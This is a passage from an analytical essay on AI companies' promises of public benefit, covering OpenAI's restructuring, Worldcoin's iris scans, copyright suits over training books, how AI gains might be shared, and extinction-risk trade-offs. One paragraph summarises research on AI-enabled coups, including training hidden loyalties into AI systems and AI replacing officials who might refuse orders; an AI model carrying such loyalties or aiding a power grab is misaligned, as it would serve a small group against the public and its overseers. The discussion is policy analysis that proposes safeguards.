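The two boards also share most of their members. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, notes that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano, do not also sit on the company's board. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second independent director. The reviewers call this the bare minimum. It was still more than OpenAI would have had to do without the memorandum, and Christiano would be an unlikely choice for a company that wanted a board that wouldn't challenge it.

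The Foundation's spending has been modest so far. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, about 0.5% of a stake that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. American law requires private foundations to give away around 5% a year, but the Foundation isn't subject to that rule. It couldn't easily have spent 5% anyway, because its wealth is mostly in shares of a company that hadn't yet gone public.

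In *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the campaigners at Not For Private Gain called the deal contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan. That seems fair. OpenAI's promise had made it a charity, which gave state officials a right to intervene that they don't have over Google or Meta. People who listened to the promise in 2015 got less than they might have expected, but the public got more control than it would have had without the promise.

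### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after failing to win control of the organisation. In 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, accusing them of stealing a charity. He had given $38 million, and wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion.

In May 2026, a jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge agreed. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains. Musk calls the verdict a "calendar technicality" in Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk donated without conditions and had supported a for-profit arm. They also accused him of trying to hurt a competitor of xAI, the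 for-profit AI company he had founded.

The trial did reveal how much private gain was possible. Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), which put the company's value at $852 billion. OpenAI's lawyers also defended its retreat from openness by pointing out that it had publicly removed the open-source aim from its certificate of incorporation in 2022, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The directors were therefore able to drop a commitment made in a founding legal document.

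OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing in June 2026, AP (2026) reported. Within days, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating how the company handles user safety, personal data and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

### World: an iris scan and the hope of an income

World began as Worldcoin, which Altman founded with Alex Blania and Max Novendstern. Its founders expected AI to make it hard to tell people from machines online, and thought that governments or companies might one day share AI's profits by paying everyone an income. Such a scheme must prevent anyone from claiming twice. To do this, World uses the Orb, a metal sphere that photographs a person's irises, turns the pattern into a code, and compares it with the codes of everyone who has already signed up. People who signed up received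 some of the project's cryptocurrency, at least in countries where the law allowed it.

The company tested the Orb largely in poorer countries. By 2022, about half a million people had signed up. That year, Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi interviewed more than 35 people in six countries for an investigation in *MIT Technology Review*. They found that recruiters had used deceptive marketing, collected more personal data than the company admitted and failed to get meaningful consent. In one Indonesian village, a furniture maker asked which charity was running the event and learned only that it was giving away money. Local operators earned a commission for each person they scanned, so they had little reason to take the time to explain what would happen to the data.

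Blania replied that the reporters had been looking at a small start-up's trial operation. That may explain some of the confusion, but the villagers had not agreed to be test subjects for a product that wealthier people would later use under better rules. The company also got immediate value from the scans, which it used to train its recognition software.

Worldcoin launched publicly in July 2023. Within days, crowds in Nairobi were queuing for tokens worth about $50, and the Kenyan government suspended the project. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that Worldcoin had broken the country's data protection law. The company had not properly assessed the risks to people's privacy, and the judge held that paying people in cryptocurrency had undermined their consent. She ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had collected in Kenya.

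Regulators elsewhere raised similar objections. Spain ordered a temporary halt in March 2024 after complaints that recruiters had scanned children and that people could not withdraw their consent. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner found that collecting images of people's faces and irises was unnecessary and excessive. In January 2025 Brazil banned payments for scans because money could distort the decision to consent, and World later paused its scanning there.

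The company can defend its privacy practices better than its recruitment. It says that the Orb deletes its photographs by default and that users can prove they are human without revealing who they are. In 2024 it began splitting each iris code into encrypted pieces and storing them with separate organisations, so that no single organisation can read the whole code. This makes data theft much less dangerous, and many banks and phone companies hold far more revealing information.

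But the design conflicts with the right to erase one's data. If World deleted someone's code entirely, that person could register again, which would defeat the purpose of the system. World argued that the split codes were anonymous and so no longer personal data. Bavaria's data protection authority, which leads the case in the European Union, was not satisfied and in December 2024 ordered the company to offer proper deletion. World appealed and said the order mostly concerned practices it had already abandoned.

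World has not provided the universal income. Its tokens are worth only what buyers will pay for them, and they give holders no share of revenue from OpenAI or any other AI company. At launch, the project reserved about three quarters of the tokens for its users and network, and most of the rest for investors and staff, who would profit if the price rose.

World now sells identity checks. In July 2026 the foundation behind it raised $52 million from a token sale to expand these checks on services such as Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). In October World launched a version for banks. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, describes it as a defence against fraud that can also verify AI agents. Abrams (2026), in *World launches World ID suite for banks*,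 notes that the company did not name a bank that had started using it.

This could still be a useful product. Faked video calls are a real problem, and the founders predicted it well before most people had noticed. But an identity check for banks doesn't give an income to the Indonesian villagers, who were among the people whose eye scans the company used to make the Orb work.

### Books copied without asking

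A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, and books are especially good material because they are long and carefully edited. Copying a whole book normally requires permission. American law makes an exception for "fair use", and courts decide whether it applies by considering the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Judges are more likely to accept copying that is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

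The companies have defended their copying partly by pointing to its benefits to the public. OpenAI told a committee of Britain's House of Lords that it would be impossible to train today's leading models without copyrighted works, and that a model trained only on very old books would not meet modern needs. Meta argued in court that making it pay for training text would harm the public interest.

Developers also have a good argument for training AI on books without a licence, one that doesn't depend on any grand promise. Copyright protects an author's words, not the facts, ideas or style in a book. Novelists learn by reading other novelists and owe them only the price of the books. American courts also allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search engine, because readers could find passages without getting a substitute for the whole book. If developers needed a licence for every page,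 perhaps only the richest companies could afford to train a model.

Two federal judges in San Francisco reached different conclusions about this argument in the same week of June 2025. In a case three writers had brought against Anthropic, William Alsup called the company's use of books for training "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. He compared the writers' complaint to objecting that teaching children to write well would produce too many competing books.

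Vince Chhabria, the judge hearing 13 authors' case against Meta, rejected that comparison. Unlike a teacher, a company with a language model can help one person produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time, and Chhabria thought a flood of such books could ruin the market for human writing. He believed that training on copyrighted works without permission would often be illegal. Meta won only because these authors had offered no good evidence that such a flood had hurt the market for their own books.

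The judges disagreed about whether copyright should protect writers from new competition or only from copies. Alsup's view fits the usual idea that anyone may compete with an author by writing a different book. Chhabria's view takes more account of how the technology works, but applying it requires evidence about sales, which may differ between cheap romances and serious biographies, for example. Neither ruling binds other judges. In February 2025, another federal judge had already rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defense. Ross had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material, though the tool did not generate text.

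The comparison with a human reader also weakens when a model memorises its training text. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that one of Meta's models had memorised almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book. They found much less memorisation of most books they tested, and companies can filter what a model produces, but a student who could recite a whole novel would not have a right to sell copies of it.

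Alsup considered separately how Anthropic got its books. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries and kept them, and he ruled that fair use did not cover building a permanent library that way. Amodei had wanted to avoid what he called the legal and business "slog". Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, which Alsup considered lawful.

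Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated copies. Authors and publishers would share about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million works, after legal costs. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covered only past conduct and gave the company no licence to train on the books in future. The payment was very large for a copyright case, but it was less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors had just valued Anthropic.

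Klein's charge of theft therefore fits some of the industry's conduct better than the rest. A judge found that Anthropic had no right to its pirated library. The same judge thought the company could legitimately train its models on books it had bought, even though the writers had not agreed and might earn nothing from second-hand copies. Writers may reasonably feel wronged by this, but a remedy would probably have to come from new law.

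### Would the harm have happened without the promise?

OpenAI probably gained the most from its promise. The promise helped it recruit researchers who could have earned more elsewhere, attracted its first donations, and gave it a better reputation than most start-ups have. The charity founded on that promise was later turned into one of the world's most valuable companies. The billions invested later are harder to credit to the promise. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, and although its contract included a warning that there might never be a profit, it surely expected to do well from the technology.

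Power across the AI industry would probably have become concentrated even without OpenAI's charitable mission, since Google and Meta built similar systems without one. OpenAI may have started the race sooner, because ChatGPT pushed its rivals to release products faster, but another company could have done the same a year or two later. It is hard to say how much that delay would have mattered.

World depended less on its grandest promise, a universal income. The people who queued in Nairobi gave up their biometric data for $50 in tokens they could sell that week, and most would probably have come for the same money without hearing the promise. Regulators in Kenya and Brazil concentrated on the payments for that reason. The promise may have mattered more to investors and employees, who put several hundred million dollars and years of work into the project, than to the people who gave up their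 data.

Of these projects, the copying of books depended least on a promise of public benefit. Anthropic and Meta took pirated copies without telling the authors, so they didn't have to persuade anyone. They argued public benefit only later, as a defence, and the argument had little effect on the outcome of the two cases. Judge Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against the companies would stop the technology. He pointed out that the companies expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars, so they would find a way to pay for the books if they really needed them. Anthropic's purchases support his point, because it lawfully bought millions of books before any judge told it to.

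## If AI creates abundance, what would make its owners share it?

Judge Chhabria expected the AI companies to earn enough to pay for any books they needed. If AI brings the abundance its builders predict, its owners will be able to pay for far more than books, but forecasts of abundance often don't address whether the owners will do so. For example, Anthropic's 2026 economic scenarios estimate how much AI could help to produce but not whether anyone could afford to buy it, as Fortune (2026) points out and Anthropic acknowledges.

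Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year. Workers get 60 of them as wages, and the owners of businesses, land and machines get 40. AI then triples output to 300 units but does most of the work, so the workers' share falls from 60% to 10%. They now get 30 units, half of what they had before.

| | Output | Workers get | Owners get | Share of owners' income transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
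| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 40 | None |
| With AI, no sharing | 300 | 30 | 270 | None |
| Workers' old income restored | 300 | 60 | 240 | 11% |
| Workers' income tripled | 300 | 180 | 120 | 56% |

Giving workers back their old income would cost the owners 11% of theirs, a smaller share than many people pay in income tax. Tripling the workers' old income would cost the owners 56%, and the owners would still have three times as much as before AI. A tax that high might discourage some of the investment behind the new output, so the real cost could be higher, but the country could clearly afford to share.

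The fall to 10% is a drastic assumption. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), labour's share of output in the United States has stayed at around 60% for over a century. That period included electrification and the computer. In the example, workers are worse off only if their share falls below 20%. Many workers also own company shares through their pensions, although ownership is very unequal. The accusation that the gains will go to a few therefore depends on AI replacing workers much more completely than earlier machines did.

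If AI creates abundance, workers will need some way to make its owners share it. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the spread of gains from earlier technologies to unions, elections and labour laws. Strikes, for example, work because employers need the strikers' labour.

### What workers lose when nobody needs their work

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take away people's influence without any sudden takeover, and even if every AI system did what its users asked. Their argument has six steps:

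1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because companies need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
3. If AI does the work instead, people lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. Markets and governments already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive entertainment, and AI will be better at supplying them.
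5. Losses in one area spread to others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying for laws that let it replace more.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

Nobody has to plan this. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster rival that doesn't.

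In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well but have little say. In the example, the government might tax the owners and give 150 units to the workers, who would then have 180. This would solve the problem of poverty but make the problem of power worse, because a government that used to depend on its citizens' taxes would now supply most of their income and could threaten to withhold it.

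In the harsher outcome, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford basic necessities even as the economy booms. This outcome requires more assumptions, because those businesses would still have human owners, at least at first. The owners would lose out too only if they handed over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push them to do this, since AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. That is possible, but less certain than workers losing their bargaining power.

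*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The scenarios also depend on whether any valuable work remains that only people can do. In simulations by economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while machines can do only some tasks, then collapse shortly before machines can do them all. If machines remain unable to do a small set of tasks, wages fall sharply and later recover. A few years of rising wages would therefore not refute Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which makes it awkward to test.

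*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Many countries with great mineral wealth have poor and badly governed populations, a pattern political scientists call the "resource curse". A government that taxes a varied economy earns more if its people are educated and healthy, while one that lives on oil mainly needs wells, pipelines and a port. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to lose interest in ordinary people in the same way. They think this "intelligence curse" could be worse than the resource curse because AI can also replace the soldiers and officials whom even an oil state needs.

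Their own examples show that the curse isn't automatic. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 per person, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that rulers spend oil money according to the threats they face. Oman's sultan had fought a long rebellion in the south, which gave him a good reason to win people over.

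Norway avoided the curse in another way. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy Norway. But the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based, was also a democracy long before it had AI. The comparison is less comforting in another respect, because oil never replaced Norwegian workers, who still pay taxes.

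Oman's sultan shared partly because he had reason to fear his people, and AI might free rulers from that fear. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone inside an AI company could train hidden loyalties into systems that the army or the government later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

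Amodei fears that machines could replace the people who might refuse a dictator's orders. Such refusals have stopped coups. In Moscow in August 1991, special forces refused an order to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outside experts check it for hidden loyalties, and that no single group have sole access to the strongest systems. Their case rests on what future systems might do, so there is no record to test it against. But it adds a danger that Kulveit and colleagues leave aside. Workers might lose their leverage slowly as companies automate, but someone might also take it from them deliberately, in a week.

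### Why the gains might spread anyway

Economists have good reasons to doubt this picture. New technology usually makes things cheaper, so a family on a lower wage may still live better if prices fall enough. But the example counts goods instead of money, so it already allows for a fall in average prices. For 30 units to be worth what 60 were before, the things workers buy would have to become half as expensive relative to everything else. That could happen with medical advice, tuition and legal help, which AI can supply very cheaply and which poorer people now often go without. It is less likely with housing, because AI can't make more land where people want to live.

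Competition also limits what the owners can keep. Andreessen relies on Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create. The share is that small because rivals quickly copy good ideas. Companies in China, Europe and the United States already release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If these stay close behind the best private models, OpenAI and Anthropic won't be able to charge much more than the cost of computing.

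This is a strong answer to the fear that a few AI companies will own everything, but a weaker one to the fear about wages, because AI can also replace workers cheaply. A café owner who pays almost nothing for an AI bookkeeper passes some of the saving on to customers and some to the landlord, but the human bookkeeper is still out of a job. Nordhaus's figure comes from the second half of the twentieth century, when most people buying the cheaper goods had wages to spend on them.

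The bookkeeper may find other work. *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, with much of the growth in healthcare, construction and management. It projects that about 11 million people will need to change occupation, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the decline in employment could be in jobs in the bottom two fifths of the pay scale. So even in this optimistic forecast, most of the upheaval falls on people with little money to see them through it. The forecast also assumes that AI will leave plenty of work for people for another ten years.

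Public pensions may be the best evidence against the intelligence curse. Pensioners can't strike, and most do no paid work, yet pensions are among the largest items in the budgets of most rich democracies. Governments pay them because pensioners vote, and because younger voters have parents and expect to grow old. If AI put most adults out of work, those adults would be a far larger voting bloc than pensioners are now and could easily outvote AI's owners.

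But today's governments pay for pensions largely by taxing people who work, so they can't neglect the workers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would depend on those companies instead. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue in such a country but to decide less and less. They could be right. Democracies have long paid people who produce nothing, but no democracy has yet been able to do without its workers. Much of the disagreement is about whether people's votes would still influence the government once their labour had lost its value.

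### American jobs and pay so far

The most discussed estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. They found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the growth trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued (reported in Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

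Employers had mostly cut back on hiring rather than laying people off. Drago and Laine had predicted this in April 2025, expecting companies to use AI first to avoid recruiting juniors and only later to fire people. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

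AI probably didn't cause the whole gap, because white-collar employment peaked when ChatGPT was about five months old and could do very little office work unsupervised. The researchers also point to higher interest rates and companies' overhiring during the pandemic. A trend that ended in 2019 might not have continued even without AI.

Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) adds that some employers were probably cutting costs in anticipation of what AI would do. If so, some people have already lost their jobs because employers expected benefits from AI that had not yet arrived. Output in these sectors has still kept growing, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). They produce over 40% of America's output with 20% of its workers. The example assumes that fewer people will produce more, but ordinary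 productivity gains look the same.

Other studies look for AI's effects more directly. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them went into worse-paid sectors. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compares 321 occupations using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude. It finds that after 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the occupations that used AI most, but it finds no effect on the number of jobs. It estimates the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

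Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, conclude that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. The lowest earners lost the most, and top earners lost nothing measurable. This pattern does not fit well with the idea that office careers are disappearing. The reported fall of 24.3% for service workers is surprisingly large, since waiters and cleaners seldom use a chatbot at work, and it may reflect only a few occupations. Official statistics are an imperfect check on these findings because they can miss jobs that new technologies create, as Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* explains.

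American unemployment was 4.3% in May 2026, and nothing so far resembles a fall in the workers' share from 60% to 10%. But the studies suggest that losses may appear in hiring and pay long before they appear in the unemployment rate, which matters for some of the plans to share the gains.

### Why "later" is a bad time to ask

Workers probably have more leverage now than they will have once AI can replace them. Companies still need electricians to build data centres and towns to approve them, and governments still depend on wage earners' taxes. People who obtain shares, tax laws or seats on boards now won't have to persuade owners and officials to help them after the abundance arrives, when both will need workers much less.

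Economists call this a commitment problem. Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson used it in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote. The elites feared revolution and could have promised to share their wealth, but nobody had reason to believe they would keep the promise once the threat had passed. The vote gave poorer men a lasting way to insist on their share.

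A promise of abundance can make people less likely to insist on a share of it. Someone who expects a generous universal income in 2035 has less reason to fight for a tax or a stake in 2026. Legislators can call such measures premature because there is no abundance to share yet. The promise doesn't have to be very believable to have this effect. In the example, workers with no guarantee would get 180 if the owners shared fully and 30 if they didn't. A one-in-five chance of the 180 gives an average of 60, which is what they have now. Workers who thought only about averages would accept the change, but four times in five they would end up with half their current income.

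The effect could work this way, but there is little evidence that it does. In June 2026 the Cornell economists Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a survey experiment on whether learning how technology replaces or helps workers changes people's support for redistribution. The experiment is closely related, but its participants don't hear a promise that the gains will be shared later.

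The promise of abundance does not seem to have made many Americans complacent. In a survey that same month, about seven in ten said that the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public fund, according to Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, though agreeing with a pollster takes no commitment. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders suggest that a different distraction, the fight over data centres, is drawing attention away from the power of the companies that own them.

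### Who would have to pay?

The proposals for sharing AI's gains differ most in whether they would oblige anyone to share. Musk has said for years that AI will bring a "universal high income", so that people can have whatever they want without working. This prediction gives nobody a claim on Tesla or SpaceX, so people would have no grounds for complaint if the money didn't arrive.

A windfall clause would oblige the companies that signed it to share their profits if those profits ever became enormous. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, proposed that a company sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they exceeded, for example, 1% of the world's output, which is now over $1 trillion a year. Signing costs little while such profits seem remote, so companies might agree today to something they would refuse once they were rich. It is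 difficult to hold them to it, however. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was the closest any leading AI company had come to a windfall clause, and OpenAI removed it in 2025, before there was any windfall. No leading company is known to have signed the full version.

AI companies have also proposed policies for governments. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) recommends a public wealth fund that would pay citizens directly, higher capital gains taxes on top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, as The Decoder reports. These measures would bind OpenAI if a legislature passed them. The paper describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers researchers grants of up to $100,000 to develop them.

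In 2025 Anthropic published a list of possible policies, including taxes on automation and public wealth funds, but said that they were not necessarily its own positions. It committed itself further in June 2026 with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which sets out what the government should do if unemployment reaches about 5%, about 10% or an unprecedented level. At 5% it proposes retraining, wage insurance and letting people hold stakes in AI companies through existing savings accounts. At 10% it proposes larger unemployment benefits, and it reserves basic income and public wealth funds for the worst case. In the same week Amodei called for governments to be ready to fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

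Anthropic has usefully put in writing that voluntary action can't replace rules that hold every company to the same standard. But its timetable faces the commitment problem, because the largest transfers would come when the most people had lost their jobs, and with them much of their power to demand a transfer. Unemployment might also stay below 10% while workers lost a great deal, if employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer graduates and holding down pay. Anthropic recognises this second risk and wants governments to watch wages and labour's share of income too. The $350 million it has pledged will fund policy research and a fellowship programme, so little of it will go directly to displaced workers.

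Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed acting now, through a bill introduced in June 2026. It would require the largest American AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their equity to a public fund. The fund would pay dividends to everyone and could also pay for housing and other public needs. Its managers would have votes and board seats, giving the public some control over the companies. The law scholars who first suggested the idea, writing for the LPE Project, wanted the public to own part of the companies and have a say in how they are run. The public would keep that say even if the companies no longer needed workers.

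The payments would start small. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, gives an estimate of about $1,000 a year for each person from a $7 trillion fund. Together, the payments would equal roughly 2% of what American employees now earn. The dividend would grow if the AI companies did, but the bill would miss gains that went to landlords, chipmakers outside its scope or ordinary companies that replaced their staff. A general tax on profits and capital gains would reach more of those owners, but some could move their money abroad, and the tax would give the public no board seats.

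The bill also has to become law and then survive in court. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, has warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, according to Prokerala's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). President Trump has also discussed government stakes with the industry, but nobody has published the terms. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic might welcome a public fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. A government that owns half of a company loses money when it restrains that company.

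Owning shares doesn't ensure that the money reaches workers, either. The Trump administration's 30 investments in companies are worth $27 billion in total, but Schena finds no rule directing the income from such stakes to people who lose their jobs to AI. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, would use the gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. These jobs would preserve some of the workers' bargaining power, because employers who compete for staff have to offer more. But most of these workers would depend on the government for their wages, just as people on a basic income would depend on it for their payments.

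Alaska has shared its oil money with almost every resident since 1982, through a fund that now holds $91 billion. The payment peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 in 2026. Residents have no firm right to any particular amount. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that legislators must approve the money each year like any other spending.

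## Can a large enough benefit justify a risk of catastrophe?

Suppose a country went further than Alaska and gave every resident a firm right to an equal share of what AI produces. The companies building AI would still be exposing those residents, and everyone else on Earth, to some risk of extinction. The companies' defenders can reply that the benefits are large enough to justify that risk.

That reply is an argument about expected value, the probability-weighted average of a choice's outcomes. Let A be the value of the future without advanced AI, let B be its value if AI goes well, and count extinction as zero. Building AI has the higher expected value if the risk of extinction is below 1 − A/B. This limit is 50% if B is twice A, and 99% if B is a hundred times A. By this argument, a large enough promised benefit would justify building AI even if extinction were almost certain.

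### Why an enormous future is a reason to wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has applied this kind of calculation to some of the largest benefits imaginable. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered what humanity could gain by settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it has about ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion people. On those assumptions, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed.

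Bostrom concluded that this is an argument for putting safety ahead of speed, although it looks like one for going as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. This version of longtermism, the view that the far future matters most, gives AI's builders no reason to hurry, though critics sometimes call longtermism their ideology.

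The formula 1 − A/B compares building AI now with never building it, whereas Bostrom compared building it now with building it later. If a benefit will still be available later, it is a poor reason to take a risk today.

Following his conclusion would require great sacrifices from people now alive, who would all die long before a ten-million-year delay ended. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base policy on reasoning that requires such extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Bostrom noted in 2003 that anyone who cares mainly about existing people would have to balance safety against speed.

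### Surgery or Russian roulette?

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) tried to work out that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that everyone will die if anyone builds it. Bostrom replies that we will all die if nobody builds it too, since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will follow. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which a healthy person can refuse to play, and instead compares humanity to a heart patient considering a risky operation.

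His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, so launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

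The 97% limit comes from comparing launching now with never launching, and from counting the thousandth extra year as worth as much as the first, so it shouldn't be read as a recommendation. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so he also uses a curve from health economics on which later years count for less. With that curve, the simple calculation still gives a limit of about 93%, but the curve presumably comes from questions about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows how people would value being alive in the year 3000. Someone who thinks that no life, however long, could be worth more than twice the one she expects should refuse any risk above 50%.

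A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's timing model, some people die during each year of waiting, but safety research makes the launch less dangerous. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk shrinks. The table applies this formula to Bostrom's death rate and to the actual one.

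| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Launch below this risk, with Bostrom's death rate (2.5% a year) | Launch below this risk, with today's actual death rate (0.76% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 39% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 3% | 1% |

Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which implies about 205 million deaths in the first year of waiting. But 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion, because most people alive today still have decades to live. His model therefore predicts about three times as many deaths during a short delay as would occur. The gap would narrow during a long wait, as today's population grew older, but many of the delays he recommends last only a few years, when the difference matters most. Bostrom also considers that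 life after a successful launch might be much better as well as longer, which is another reason to launch sooner.

He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a dangerous system to study directly, and to slow down after perhaps some weeks or months. He therefore advises developing the capability quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models a policy of launching only when safety tests go well, although the tests he imagines can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

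This advice would be hard to follow because the pause would come when the commercial and military rewards for going ahead were greatest. Bostrom says that it's unclear which company is ahead, and that the leader's advantage is only a few months. A company that rushed ahead and then felt unable to pause would have taken on the extra risk without getting the safety meant to justify it.

### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

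AI companies promise abundance as well as longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger greater wealth could justify. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow but carries a yearly risk of killing everyone. Society can switch the AI off at any time and keep the gains.

To decide when to stop, we need to know what a year of life is worth. American regulators value a life at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times what the average American consumes. Jones calls this ratio v, so v is now 6. Running the AI for another year raises everyone's consumption by g, but there is a chance d of losing lives worth v times that consumption. The gamble is worthwhile as long as d × v is less than g, so the best stopping point is where

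v = g/d

Suppose that g is 10% and d is 1%. Since v is 6 today, the expected loss of life from another year is worth 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so society should continue. As people grow richer, each extra dollar means less to them and their lives become more valuable relative to money, so v rises. Society should stop when v reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

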